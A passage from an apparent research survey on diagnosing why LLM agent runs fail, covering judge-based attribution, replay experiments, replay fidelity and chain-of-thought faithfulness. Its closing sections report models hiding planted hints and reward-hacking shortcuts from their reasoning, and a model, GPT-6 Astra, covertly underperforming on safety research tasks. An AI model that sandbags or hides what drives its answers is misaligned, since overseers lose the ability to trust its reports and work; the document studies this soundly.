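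It is sometimes easy to predict how a run would have gone if one step had been different. If the agent put the wrong order number in its last call and everything before that was right, the effect of correcting the number is clear. It is much harder to predict what an agent would have done over the next 30 steps if it had chosen a different search term at step 3. In that case the judge has to guess, and it may well pick whichever step looks most like a mistake.

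Something can look like a mistake, and be one, without having caused the failure. MAST, the list of 14 failure types, shows how this happens. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes its three groups: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and failures to verify results. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection behind MAST now covers 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, with labels from a language model. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to its own agents and compared failed runs with successful ones. These are the shares of runs labelled "incorrect verification", which means that the agent approved an erroneous output:

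| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The label predicts failure for all three models. But half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs have it too, so the flaw it marks is often harmless. We should also expect the label in failed runs whatever went wrong first, because an agent that checks its work and then submits a wrong answer has approved that answer.

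Suppose the refund agent had checked the refund against the order list before finishing. The list contained only the lamp, so the check would have passed. A judge could correctly label this "incorrect verification". But a more careful check against the same list would also have passed, so the shop would have to change what the agent checks against.

### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif asked how well a rule could find the decisive step without reading anything. They ran several agents on τ-bench, which simulates an airline and a shop whose data is stored in a database that researchers can reset. For each failed run, they carried out the task's correct actions on a fresh copy of the database to see how it should look at the end. They defined the decisive step as the agent's first change to the data after which those actions could no longer produce that result.

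Most of the failures had no decisive step. The agent had done nothing irreversible and had stopped early, for example by looking up a customer's details and then transferring her to a human without changing her reservation. For these runs, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In one set of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66, or 11%.

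As a result, always naming the last step does very well on some of these sets:

| Agent and domain | Failures with a step that replay confirms | Accuracy of always naming the last step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail | 2% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 35% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B, airline | 15% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, airline | 26% | 15% |

On the three Llama sets, the rule beat every method that Naagarajan and Streif tested, including a GPT-4o judge. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the labels were in the middle of the run instead, and the rule performed near chance. Most of its success therefore came from the convention for labelling runs in which the agent gave up.

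That convention has some basis in Who&When's definition of a decisive step, because the run might have succeeded if the agent had changed the reservation instead of transferring the customer. But "the agent failed when it gave up" is true of nearly all these runs and doesn't explain to the developer why the agent gave up.

Judges can score low on these sets even when they read the run correctly, because they may define the decisive step differently from the labels. A Mistral judge identified the labeled step in 41% of the smaller Llama model's airline failures and 5% of the larger one's. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%. Before that, it had often looked for an earlier root cause, which is arguably what a developer would want.

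Naagarajan and Streif say that the last-step rule is most accurate where few failures have a confirmed decisive step. Their retail figures fit that account, but their airline figures fit it poorly. In the airline runs, the smaller Llama model has the largest share of failures with a confirmed decisive step, yet the rule's accuracy for that model is among the highest. One reason may be that 14 of the model's 34 failed runs have only one step, and any rule would pick the right step in those runs.

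These high figures don't carry over to Who&When, where always naming the same step is right at most 16% of the time on the automatically assembled teams (naming the first step) and 12% on the hand-designed ones (naming the last). The original 8.8% was worse than always naming the last step. The best later results, 52% and 28%, are clearly better than any fixed choice, so some methods do get information from the text.

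Naagarajan and Streif propose that every benchmark report the difference, which they call positional lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed position

The candidates are the first, middle and last steps. To avoid favouring the baseline, the best position is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half. Anyone can calculate L from a benchmark's published labels. However, L corrects only for position, so the word classifier on Who&When Pro would pass with a very high score.

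### When no single step is decisive

All these scores assume that each failed run has one decisive step. This invented run has none. A customer asks the shop's agent to send a replacement kettle, in red, to her new address. At step 4 the agent copies her old address into the order, and at step 9 it selects the blue kettle. The task succeeds only if the red kettle goes to the new address.

| Address at step 4 | Colour at step 9 | Outcome |
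| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Blue | Failure (the actual run) |
| New | Blue | Failure |
| Old | Red | Failure |
| New | Red | Success |

The but-for test fails here. No single correction rescues the run, so no step meets the definition. The smallest set of corrections that works is the pair.

Suppose steps 4 and 9 are equally good answers. If a benchmark requires one label and its annotators pick step 4, a judge that names step 9 gets no credit.

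The answer also depends on whether the agent redoes the later steps after the correction. The table holds the colour fixed, but an agent that redoes those steps may choose red this time. If it gets the colour wrong in only 30% of attempts, correcting the address would lead to success in the other 70%, and step 4 would look decisive after all. Two investigators could therefore correct the same step and disagree about whether it was decisive, because one kept the rest of the run and the other let the agent redo it.

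Runs often contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the 143 annotated runs in TRAIL have more than one marked error, with an average of four. It is unknown how many of those errors would have been enough to cause failure on their own.

Other runs have more than one candidate for the decisive step. In the refund run, the agent could have avoided the wrong refund by calling the lookup tool again, by asking the customer which order she meant, or by not sending the refund. Zhang and colleagues' definition selects the earliest candidate, but a benchmark can reasonably use another rule. The annotation rules in *SearchAuditor* (2026) mark the step that set the wrong path, even if the agent could have recovered later. For the refund, that would probably be the sentence "I can refund this one". Naagarajan and Streif's rule would mark the refund call, because it is the first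 step to change anything in the shop's records. A judge would therefore need to give each benchmark a different answer, even if its account of what happened stayed the same. Correcting a step and rerunning the agent doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *ReplayRCA* (2026) notes that a change that rescues a run need not be at the earliest cause.

### Disagreement between experts

Experts often disagree about which steps to blame. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experienced AI engineers read 289 failed runs independently. The engineers could mark any number of steps as failure-inducing, and for each one they wrote down what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, 16% were marked by all three, 28% by two and 56% by only one.

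In and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different ideas of a correct run. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another finds it acceptable to start by writing code, so only the first marks that start as an error. They conclude that several attributions can be valid at once. This is surely true of some runs, but when only one of three experts marks a step, the other two may also have missed an error, or the one may have misjudged the step. The level of agreement can't show which explanation is right, because all three experts read the same text and none of them tested whether correcting the step would change the outcome.

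How much experts disagree depends on what they have to decide. For *TrajAudit* (2026), annotators looked for the earliest decisive error in runs by coding agents, and their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 on a software benchmark, but its annotators were sorting failures into categories that separate the agent's mistakes from defects in the task. Published labels can also hide disagreement. Chen and colleagues had the three annotators for TraceElephant discuss each run until they all agreed, so every final label looks equally certain.

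Judges look more capable when the scoring allows for several answers. In and colleagues ran each judge three times per run, ranked the steps by how often the judge named them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On their score, where 1 means a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 on hand-designed teams and 0.79 on automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. These results show that judges flag many of the same steps as experts, but not that either group has found the cause. In and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that the poor results on Who&When came from the benchmark's assumption of a single answer and not from any weakness in the models.

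### What reading is good for

An LLM judge can read a transcript in a single call. Human annotators in one study needed about half an hour for each run by a hand-designed team, and the whole project took some 346 hours of expert time. Reading also works when nobody can run the agent again. The shop can't ask a real customer to repeat the conversation, and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

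Sometimes the transcript is enough to reject an explanation. For example, a judge might blame the agent for overlooking a kettle in the order list when the transcript shows that the list didn't include one. Dates, amounts and contradictions between steps are also easy to check.

Reading a failed run is mainly useful for choosing which steps to test, since an agent may take 50 of them. It helps to ask more than one judge, because missing a possible cause does more harm than testing an extra one. In and colleagues found that models from different families disagree more with each other than one model does with itself. On the hand-designed teams, one answer from each of three models scored up to 0.50, while the best single model scored 0.44 with three answers. In *MAESTRO* (2026), however, judges that agreed on whether a run had succeeded often disagreed about the type of failure.

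Attributions may be more useful in aggregate than individually. Zhang and colleagues found that their procedures were better at identifying which agents tend to be responsible across many runs than which agent was responsible in any one of them. This helps a developer decide which agent to examine first, provided that the judge isn't biased against a particular one. For example, the judge may blame an agent that always writes the final answer for errors that it only passed on.

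A judge's answer is easier to use if the judge names several steps, is allowed to say that no single step was decisive, and gives a specific correction for each step, as In and colleagues' annotators did. For the refund run, a good judge might suggest calling the lookup tool again after the timeout, asking the customer for the order number, and refusing to refund an item that isn't on the list. The shop can try each of these corrections, alone and in combination.

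## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the run

An investigator can suggest corrections from the refund transcript but can't tell from it whether they would have worked. A replay tests this by restoring the run to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting the agent continue. Holland's problem remains because the original run still has only one outcome, but the new continuations share its history up to the change, which makes them much closer comparisons than runs on other tasks.

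### Placebo replays

The procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the state before step t, including the agent's conversation so far and the systems it acts on.
2. Change one thing, such as the agent's action at step t.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end with the same settings, and repeat this several times because its choices vary.
4. Do the same with the original action instead of the change. This is the placebo replay.

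The placebo replay is necessary because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt without any help. It also accounts for any effect of the restart itself. The benchmark *ReplayRCA* subtracts one success rate from the other and calls the difference causal repair:

causal repair = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the original action, a′ is the replacement, and k is the number of continuations for each action (5 in the benchmark). Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier refund calculations.

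To try this on the refund run, the shop would need a test copy of its order system and a program that plays the customer. The investigator goes back to the order lookup and has the agent ask the customer for the kettle's order number instead. In this invented example, the agent refunds the kettle in four of five continuations. In four of the five placebo replays, it repeats the lookup, gets the same cut-off list and refunds the lamp. In the fifth, it notices that the list doesn't name the item and asks the customer. The causal repair is 4/5 − 1/5, or +60 points, whereas without the placebo the investigator would have credited the correction with 80.

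Five continuations of each kind are too few to settle a single case. If the replacement made no difference and five of the ten continuations were going to succeed anyway, at least four of those five successes would still fall among the continuations with the replacement about one time in ten. If 16 of 20 continuations succeeded with the replacement and 4 of 20 without it, a similar calculation puts the probability of a result at least that favorable to the replacement below one in a thousand.

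### What ReplayRCA found

*ReplayRCA* uses a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy stored next to the current one. The simulation is deterministic, so the software can rebuild any earlier state by rerunning the recorded actions. It checks that every tool result matches the original exactly. A program, rather than a judge, then compares the final refunds, cancellations, stock changes and e-mails with the expected ones.

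The benchmark covers 62 failed runs by three small models, averaging 66 steps each. It includes only failures that the agents tended to repeat. To be included, an agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeed in no more than one of five placebo replays from its first irreversible action. Thirteen models then read each run, knowing that it had failed, and named one step and one replacement action. They couldn't send the agent advice, because the software removed or shortened any free text in the action.

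Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so these results don't establish a ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised that setting. There were five failures that no model repaired.

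In one baseline, the software picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there. The agents then succeeded in 27.7% of continuations, even though the makers had selected persistent failures. Many of the random steps probably came before the mistake, which the agent didn't always make again. Subtracting the placebo removed this apparent benefit, leaving the baseline with a score of −0.6.

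Always naming the last step does badly here, although it did well on some of Naagarajan and Streif's labels. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last one, a loss of 17.1 points (interval 6 to 28). When models freely chose the last step, their corrections succeeded 90% of the time, but most of these runs were missing only one action at the end.

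Knowing that a run failed may make diagnosis easier. In a second test, models followed the same runs as they unfolded, without knowing the outcome, and could replace one irreversible action before the agent carried it out. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower than it had on the finished runs. The other three models that took both tests showed no detectable change, so the effect may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

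### Why a working repair may not identify the cause

In one of the 62 runs, the agent paid a customer the right compensation for late deliveries but sent her an incomplete e-mail, or so the checker's only complaint suggests. The models proposed these repairs:

| Proposed by | Replacement action | Successes | Placebo successes | Causal repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven models | Step 43: send a corrected e-mail | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
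| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | Step 43: send a corrected e-mail | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 34: look up an order | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Step 34: look up a different order | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Step 42: refund a different amount | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

Looking up an order at step 34 and rewriting the e-mail at step 43 can both score +60, but the failure can't have begun at both steps. *ReplayRCA* gives a simpler example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and sends the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount at step 40 may each rescue the run. The benchmark accepts either fix because it measures whether an intervention works.

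A late repair can also work because it gives the agent an answer it never found. If the investigator replaces the lamp refund with a refund for the kettle, the run succeeds every time, but the shop already knew the refund was for the wrong item. Making the agent look something up is more informative, because the agent then has to use the information itself.

Running the whole task again is even less informative, because the new run may avoid the original problem by taking a different route. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the history before the intervention and checking whether the repair corrected the original failure mechanism. In *ReplayRCA*, unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures.

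### Resampling each step

An investigator with no particular correction in mind can have the agent make the same decision again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) bases this method on a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier variables and chance. To intervene, an investigator sets one variable and lets the later ones follow. At each step k of a run, the agent receives a state sₖ, which contains its instructions, tools and message history. It draws an action aₖ from its policy π(· | sₖ), the model's probabilities for each possible next action, and the environment returns a result oₖ. At the end of the run, an outcome function gives a score y between 0 and 1.

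Shah's software offers five interventions:

| Intervention | In the refund run |
| --- | --- |
| Resample the action | Let the agent decide again whether to refund |
| Set the action | Make the agent ask for the order number |
| Replace the tool result | Give the agent the full order list |
| Edit the context | Reword the policy line |
| Change the model | Let another model continue from this step |

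To find the step responsible, the software resamples each step in turn. It keeps all earlier actions fixed, redraws the action at step k and runs the agent forward many times. Because this also redraws every later action, a harmless early step can appear to have an effect. Suppose the agent always makes the same lookup and gets the same cut-off list, then decides to refund without asking in 60% of attempts. Once it has decided, it always sends the refund.

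| Step resampled | Failure rate | Change from the failed run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order lookup | 60% | −40 points |
| Decision to refund | 60% | −40 points |
| Refund call | 100% | 0 |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, but only because resampling the lookup also makes the agent decide again. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. He calls this step the point of commitment, and here it is the decision to refund.

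The result of this rule depends on the number of replays. If the agent backs out of the refund call in 3% of attempts, a small experiment will probably miss the effect, and the rule will select the decision. With enough replays to detect the effect, it will select the call instead. Also requiring a minimum effect size would help.

Resampling also can't find a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the policy line always misleads the agent, the failure rate stays at 100% whichever step the investigator resamples, so the rule selects nothing. The failures in *ReplayRCA* come close to this, since the placebo replays used to select them succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. In such cases the investigator has to change the text or the tool result.

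### Dividing responsibility between two errors

Testing one step at a time gives misleading answers when errors interact. For example, a run may fail only if the agent notes the wrong order number and also skips a re-check. Correcting either error alone prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to 200% of the failure.

Shah divides the responsibility among the steps with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for sharing a joint result among players. v(S) is the failure rate when the steps in set S keep their original actions and the agent redraws the rest. The method adds steps to S one at a time and records how much each raises the failure rate. A step's share of the responsibility is its average increase over all possible orders.

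The next table assumes that the agent never repeats an error when it redraws a step. In the left-hand case, the run fails only if both errors occur, while in the right-hand case either error is enough, as with the replacement kettle that had the wrong address and the wrong colour.

| Original actions kept | Failure needs both errors | Either error is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
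| First error only | 0 | 1 |
| Second error only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for each error | ½ | ½ |

If the failure needs both errors, each error adds 0 when it comes first in the order and 1 when it comes second, for an average of ½. If either error is enough, each adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which also averages ½. The credits are the same in both cases, so they don't show the developer whether fixing one error would prevent the failure or both must be fixed. The failure rates in the table do show this, so a report should include them with the credits.

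Shah has tested these estimates only on synthetic models with known answers. In one of them, failure requires errors at two steps, and the agent makes each error 30% of the time when it redraws the step. The exact credit for each step is 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the method finds the causes of real agents' failures. The demonstrations use simulated tools, and Shah excludes real tools with lasting effects.

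### Testing hypotheses from the log

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replayed runs of real agent systems, mostly Magentic-One, to test explanations that a language model had drawn from the logs. A model divided each failed run into trials, each made up of a plan and the steps that followed from it. For each trial, it suggested what had gone wrong and wrote a new plan or instruction to fix it. The system then continued from the new plan or instruction three times.

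Ma and colleagues counted a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeeded. They called it refuted if the agents carried out the change at least twice without much progress, and partially validated if the agents made progress but still mostly failed. The remaining cases were inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the new instruction. The three sets of tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks that require searching for information.

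| Tasks | Trials tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Replay validated 49 of the 234 hypotheses, about a fifth, and was inconclusive for more than half. The success rates across continuations were 17.6% for each of the first two sets and 27.5% for the third. In a separate system for mathematics problems, the rate was 49.0%.

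One of the model's refuted hypotheses was that, on a question about a train's arrival time, the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the agent was told to go straight to the bottom of a page, but its browser tool could scroll only one screen at a time. Ma and colleagues later added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDFs, after which interventions solved three cases that had been inconclusive. A replay that fails because the agent can't carry out the correction can therefore still help a developer.

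The main weakness is that DoVer compared the continuations with the original failure and not with placebo replays. If an agent would succeed in 20% of attempts without any correction, at least two of three attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, and DoVer would count a useless correction as validated. This error rate matters on the harder tasks, where only about 15% of hypotheses pass. "Refuted" is also too strong in some cases. The run may still fail when the hypothesis is correct, because a second error is enough to cause failure or the new instruction was a poor remedy.

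The experiments used GPT-4o, so their success rates are an outdated measure of what models can repair. *ReplayRCA* provides a better measure for 2026, although its scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the rules for interventions differ.

### Whether the restored run matches the original

Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs, because messages alone weren't enough to restore a run. They had to collect new failures with checkpoints. Even a checkpoint may omit something that affects the rest of the run.

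The word "replay" can be ambiguous. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes running a live model again from reconstructing a run with stored responses. Stored responses make the reconstruction repeatable, which is useful for checking what happened. But they can't show what the agent would have done next after a change, because they come from the original run.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how well snapshots restored 24 states in AgentCE-Bench, the environment with random tool failures. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could introduce differences. The restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones, and the program started with the same random seed as in the live run. Yet the continuations from 9 of the 24 states differed from the live run when 5% of tool calls failed, and those from 20 of the 24 differed when 20% failed.

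The snapshot did not include the position in the stream of random numbers. A seed determines the whole sequence, but the live run had already used part of it by the time of the snapshot. The restored runs started the sequence from the beginning, so their tool calls failed at different points. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, all 24 states matched at both failure rates.

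Two simpler checks would have missed the error. Five copies restored from the same snapshot matched each other in all 24 states, because they all started from the same wrong position. The final grades also matched in every state, because the program kept retrying failed calls until they worked. To catch this kind of error, an investigator has to compare the restored run with the live one, or with a run rebuilt from the beginning under the same seed.

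How closely the restored state must match the original depends on the question. Exact replay means the continuation is identical when the agent's choices and the random numbers are the same. An investigator needs this to learn what would have happened in this run with the same random tool failures. Equality of distributions means only that each kind of continuation is as likely from the restored state as from the original. This is enough to estimate an average such as causal repair. A different position in the random stream doesn't bias the average if the starting positions vary. But if all five continuations use the same random numbers, they share tool failures and provide less evidence than five independent ones.

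Exact replay is often impossible with a model on someone else's servers. Shah notes that the way the provider groups requests can cause small numerical differences that change the output, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one hosted model identical requests with the same seed at a temperature above 0, and it reproduced none of four responses. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted test was small, and they couldn't rule out that the provider had ignored the seed.

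### Fidelity in AppWorld

AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as e-mail, music and payments, gave better results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no differences when they started ten tasks five times each, or when they restored five tasks partway through. They had earlier found that just copying the database files back didn't work, because the software kept using a version in memory, and it gave no error message.

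Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined 71 failed AppWorld runs by an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They executed its recorded code again without changes, so no model had to make any decisions. They did this with the settings declared for the original runs, and again with the random number generator reset before each interaction. The number of runs that matched depended on what they compared:

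| What had to match | Declared settings | Random generator reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printed outputs, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run took too long to finish, so its final state is unknown. The gap between the two methods falls from 26 runs to 4 when printed output is ignored. Most mismatches in that output came from the expiry times of login tokens. These mismatches may be harmless when the software executes fixed code, but a live agent might react to the different text.

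A replayed run can also pass every check and still behave differently later. In one case, the agent had logged in 20 times. With the declared settings, each login produced a new token, but resetting the generator produced the same token every time. Both versions passed the strictest check. Liu and Lu then logged out and tried to reuse the first token. The version with 20 tokens accepted it, while the other rejected it because logging out had cancelled its only token. An investigator testing a repair that needed the first token would have got opposite results from the two versions.

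Excluding runs that don't match can bias a study too. With the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed the strictest check, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins did. None of the runs that used several apps passed. Liu and Lu didn't test whether excluding these runs would change the results of a debugging study, but it creates the same missing-data problem as crashes that delete logs.

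### Changing what the agent sees or what has happened

A replay can change the text the agent sees, the state of the world or both. Suppose h is the history the agent sees and w is the state of the systems it acts on, and h′ and w′ are the altered versions. Changing only the history measures a controlled direct effect:

E[Y(h′, w)] − E[Y(h, w)]

Changing an event before it happens measures the total effect, because both the history and the world may then be different:

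E[Y(h′, w′)] − E[Y(h, w)]

The agent copied the old address into the order for the replacement kettle at step 4. If an investigator edited only the transcript to show the new address, the order system would still hold the old one. The parcel would then probably still go to the old address, and the error would seem to have hardly mattered. The agent would also have a correct history and an incorrect order, which could never happen in a normal run. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to go back to step 4 and enter the right address, so that it appears in both the transcript and the order system. Reading the cut-off list didn't change the order system, so giving the agent a full list at that point is enough to measure the total effect.

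Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments of both kinds. In a repeated game about cooperation, researchers changed only the history, replacing 78 of 80 recorded rounds with cooperative ones, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. ChainSWE instead changed the world, in this case the code that agents started from when fixing a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each task started from correct code, but 36.5% when they inherited the code from earlier tasks.

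Some replays stop after one decision. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, keep the run fixed up to that point, edit the context, and sample the agent's next action several times. They then compare these samples with samples from the original context. This takes little compute, and later events can't obscure the result. But it measures only the effect on the next action, and a better action may not be enough to make the run succeed.

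### A reporting standard for causal claims

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. Researchers should restore a state from which the agent can continue, remove or change the suspected factor, and let the same agent proceed. They should repeat the continuations unless they have shown that replay is exact. They can instead use an indirect method of attribution if they report its uncertainty and have validated it against the results of such interventions on a representative set of cases.

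The change made before replaying a run has to match the suspected cause. Researchers can correct errors in the history, insert an error, or attribute the same text to a different source, such as the user instead of the agent. As a control, they can also replace the history with harmless text of the same length, because shortening the history may itself alter the agent's behaviour.

The standard also requires a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely the restored run matches the live one when nobody has edited the history. For claims that need exact replay, researchers report how often the two runs agree under the same random numbers. For claims about averages, they show that the results differ by no more than a margin chosen beforehand. They must also show that their check can detect differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshot check caught all 45 changes they planted, but it couldn't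 detect the random position because the snapshot didn't include it.

Liu and Lu's results suggest that a certificate should also include what the researchers compared and when, what the agent will do after the restoration, and how many runs the researchers couldn't restore.

Few studies seem to meet even part of the standard. Two language models classified 41 papers on agent failures. One identified a single paper that restored a working state and let the same agent continue, and the other identified three. These counts are rough because both classifications were based on summaries rather than the full papers. The standard is also untested, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet run the full experiment they propose.

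Investigators often can't restore a run for replay, because the model or the customer is no longer available or the agent has sent an e-mail that nobody can take back. Even when a working copy exists, adding checkpoints to a system takes considerable engineering, as Ma and colleagues found. Replays also take a lot of compute. Testing one correction at each of 66 steps, with five continuations and five placebo replays per step, would take 660 continuations.

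For hosted models, the standard lets investigators compare averages over repeated continuations instead of replaying the run exactly. This only partly solves the problem after a real incident, because showing that the restored system behaves like the live one requires several live continuations from the same state, and the incident provides only one. The standard's other option, a validated method of attribution, may be more practical here, but it requires test cases similar to the incident.

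If neither route is available, the standard would classify the claim as unverified, which doesn't mean it is false. In the refund run, the shop could still rebuild the order system with two invented orders, reproduce the timeout and see how often the current agent refunds the wrong one. That would fairly test whether a cut-off list causes wrong refunds in general, but it would be weaker evidence about the original refund, especially if the provider has changed the model since.

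## Reasoning written before the action

If nobody can replay a run, the best remaining clue may be the agent's chain of thought. In the refund run, the agent wrote, "Policy covers the most recent order, so I can refund this one." An investigator who blames the policy because of this sentence could be making any of three claims:

| Claim | In the refund run | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reasoning mentions the factor | The agent wrote about the policy | Read the text |
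| The factor changed the behaviour | Under a clearer policy, the agent would not have refunded the lamp | Change the policy and compare many runs with and without the change |
| The sentence changed the behaviour | Without this sentence, the agent would have been less likely to refund the lamp | Keep the policy, remove the sentence and let the agent continue many times |

Any of these can be true without the others. The policy line might lead the agent to refund the lamp even if the agent never mentions the policy. The agent might also mention the policy in a run where it would have refunded the lamp under any policy. And removing the sentence about the policy from the agent's reasoning might change nothing even if the policy line caused the refund, because the agent can still read the policy in its prompt.

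Researchers call a self-report faithful if it names the factors that changed the behaviour. To measure this, they need a factor whose effect they know, so they usually plant one.

### Planted hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert or example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

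Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

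Anthropic's researchers also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Models that learned in training to rely on the hints mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. An investigator who reads only the reasoning is therefore likely to miss this kind of shortcut.

Young repeated the hint test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

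The rate also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the consistency hints and 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So a model's average rate is a poor guide to whether it would mention the particular factor an investigator suspects.

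A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The 87.5% is probably too high, because a keyword can appear without an admission that the hint mattered. The gap is still large enough that investigators should ask for the reasoning as well as the final message. The results also depend on the labelling method. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

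These figures may not apply to the closed models of late 2026, but OpenAI has reported a related result for one of them, GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as AI capabilities research. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. The researchers had first noticed the underperformance in ordinary work sessions, and in most of those the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Comparing the two framings showed an effect that they could easily have missed by reading the reasoning.

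Training can make models disclose more of what influences their answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained a small open model on questions with planted cues and raised a monitor's score from 0.47 to 0.82 in a single training run. The test questions had planted cues too, so this doesn't show that the model would disclose other influences.

### Problems with the hint test

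The hint test needs something like a placebo replay, because an answer can change even without a hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated an earlier Anthropic test and found such changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of 198 questions wrong on its first attempt without a hint. On a second attempt, also without a hint, it got 16 of those 52 right. If the second prompt had contained a hint, the test would have counted these 16 answers as hint use and marked the model as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

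Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 20 would have switched without the hint. If the model mentions the hint in half of the other 80 cases and in none of the 20, the measured disclosure rate is 40% instead of 50%. Anthropic's later work corrects for random guessing among all the options, but METR points out that a model can often rule out one or two options first, which makes a lucky guess more likely. Young set the sampling temperature to 0, which should reduce chance switches but may not eliminate them on hosted models.

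Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the definition of faithfulness. They argue that written reasoning has to compress a computation spread across the whole network into sentences, so it will always leave something out. On questions that require several steps, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they could generate more text.

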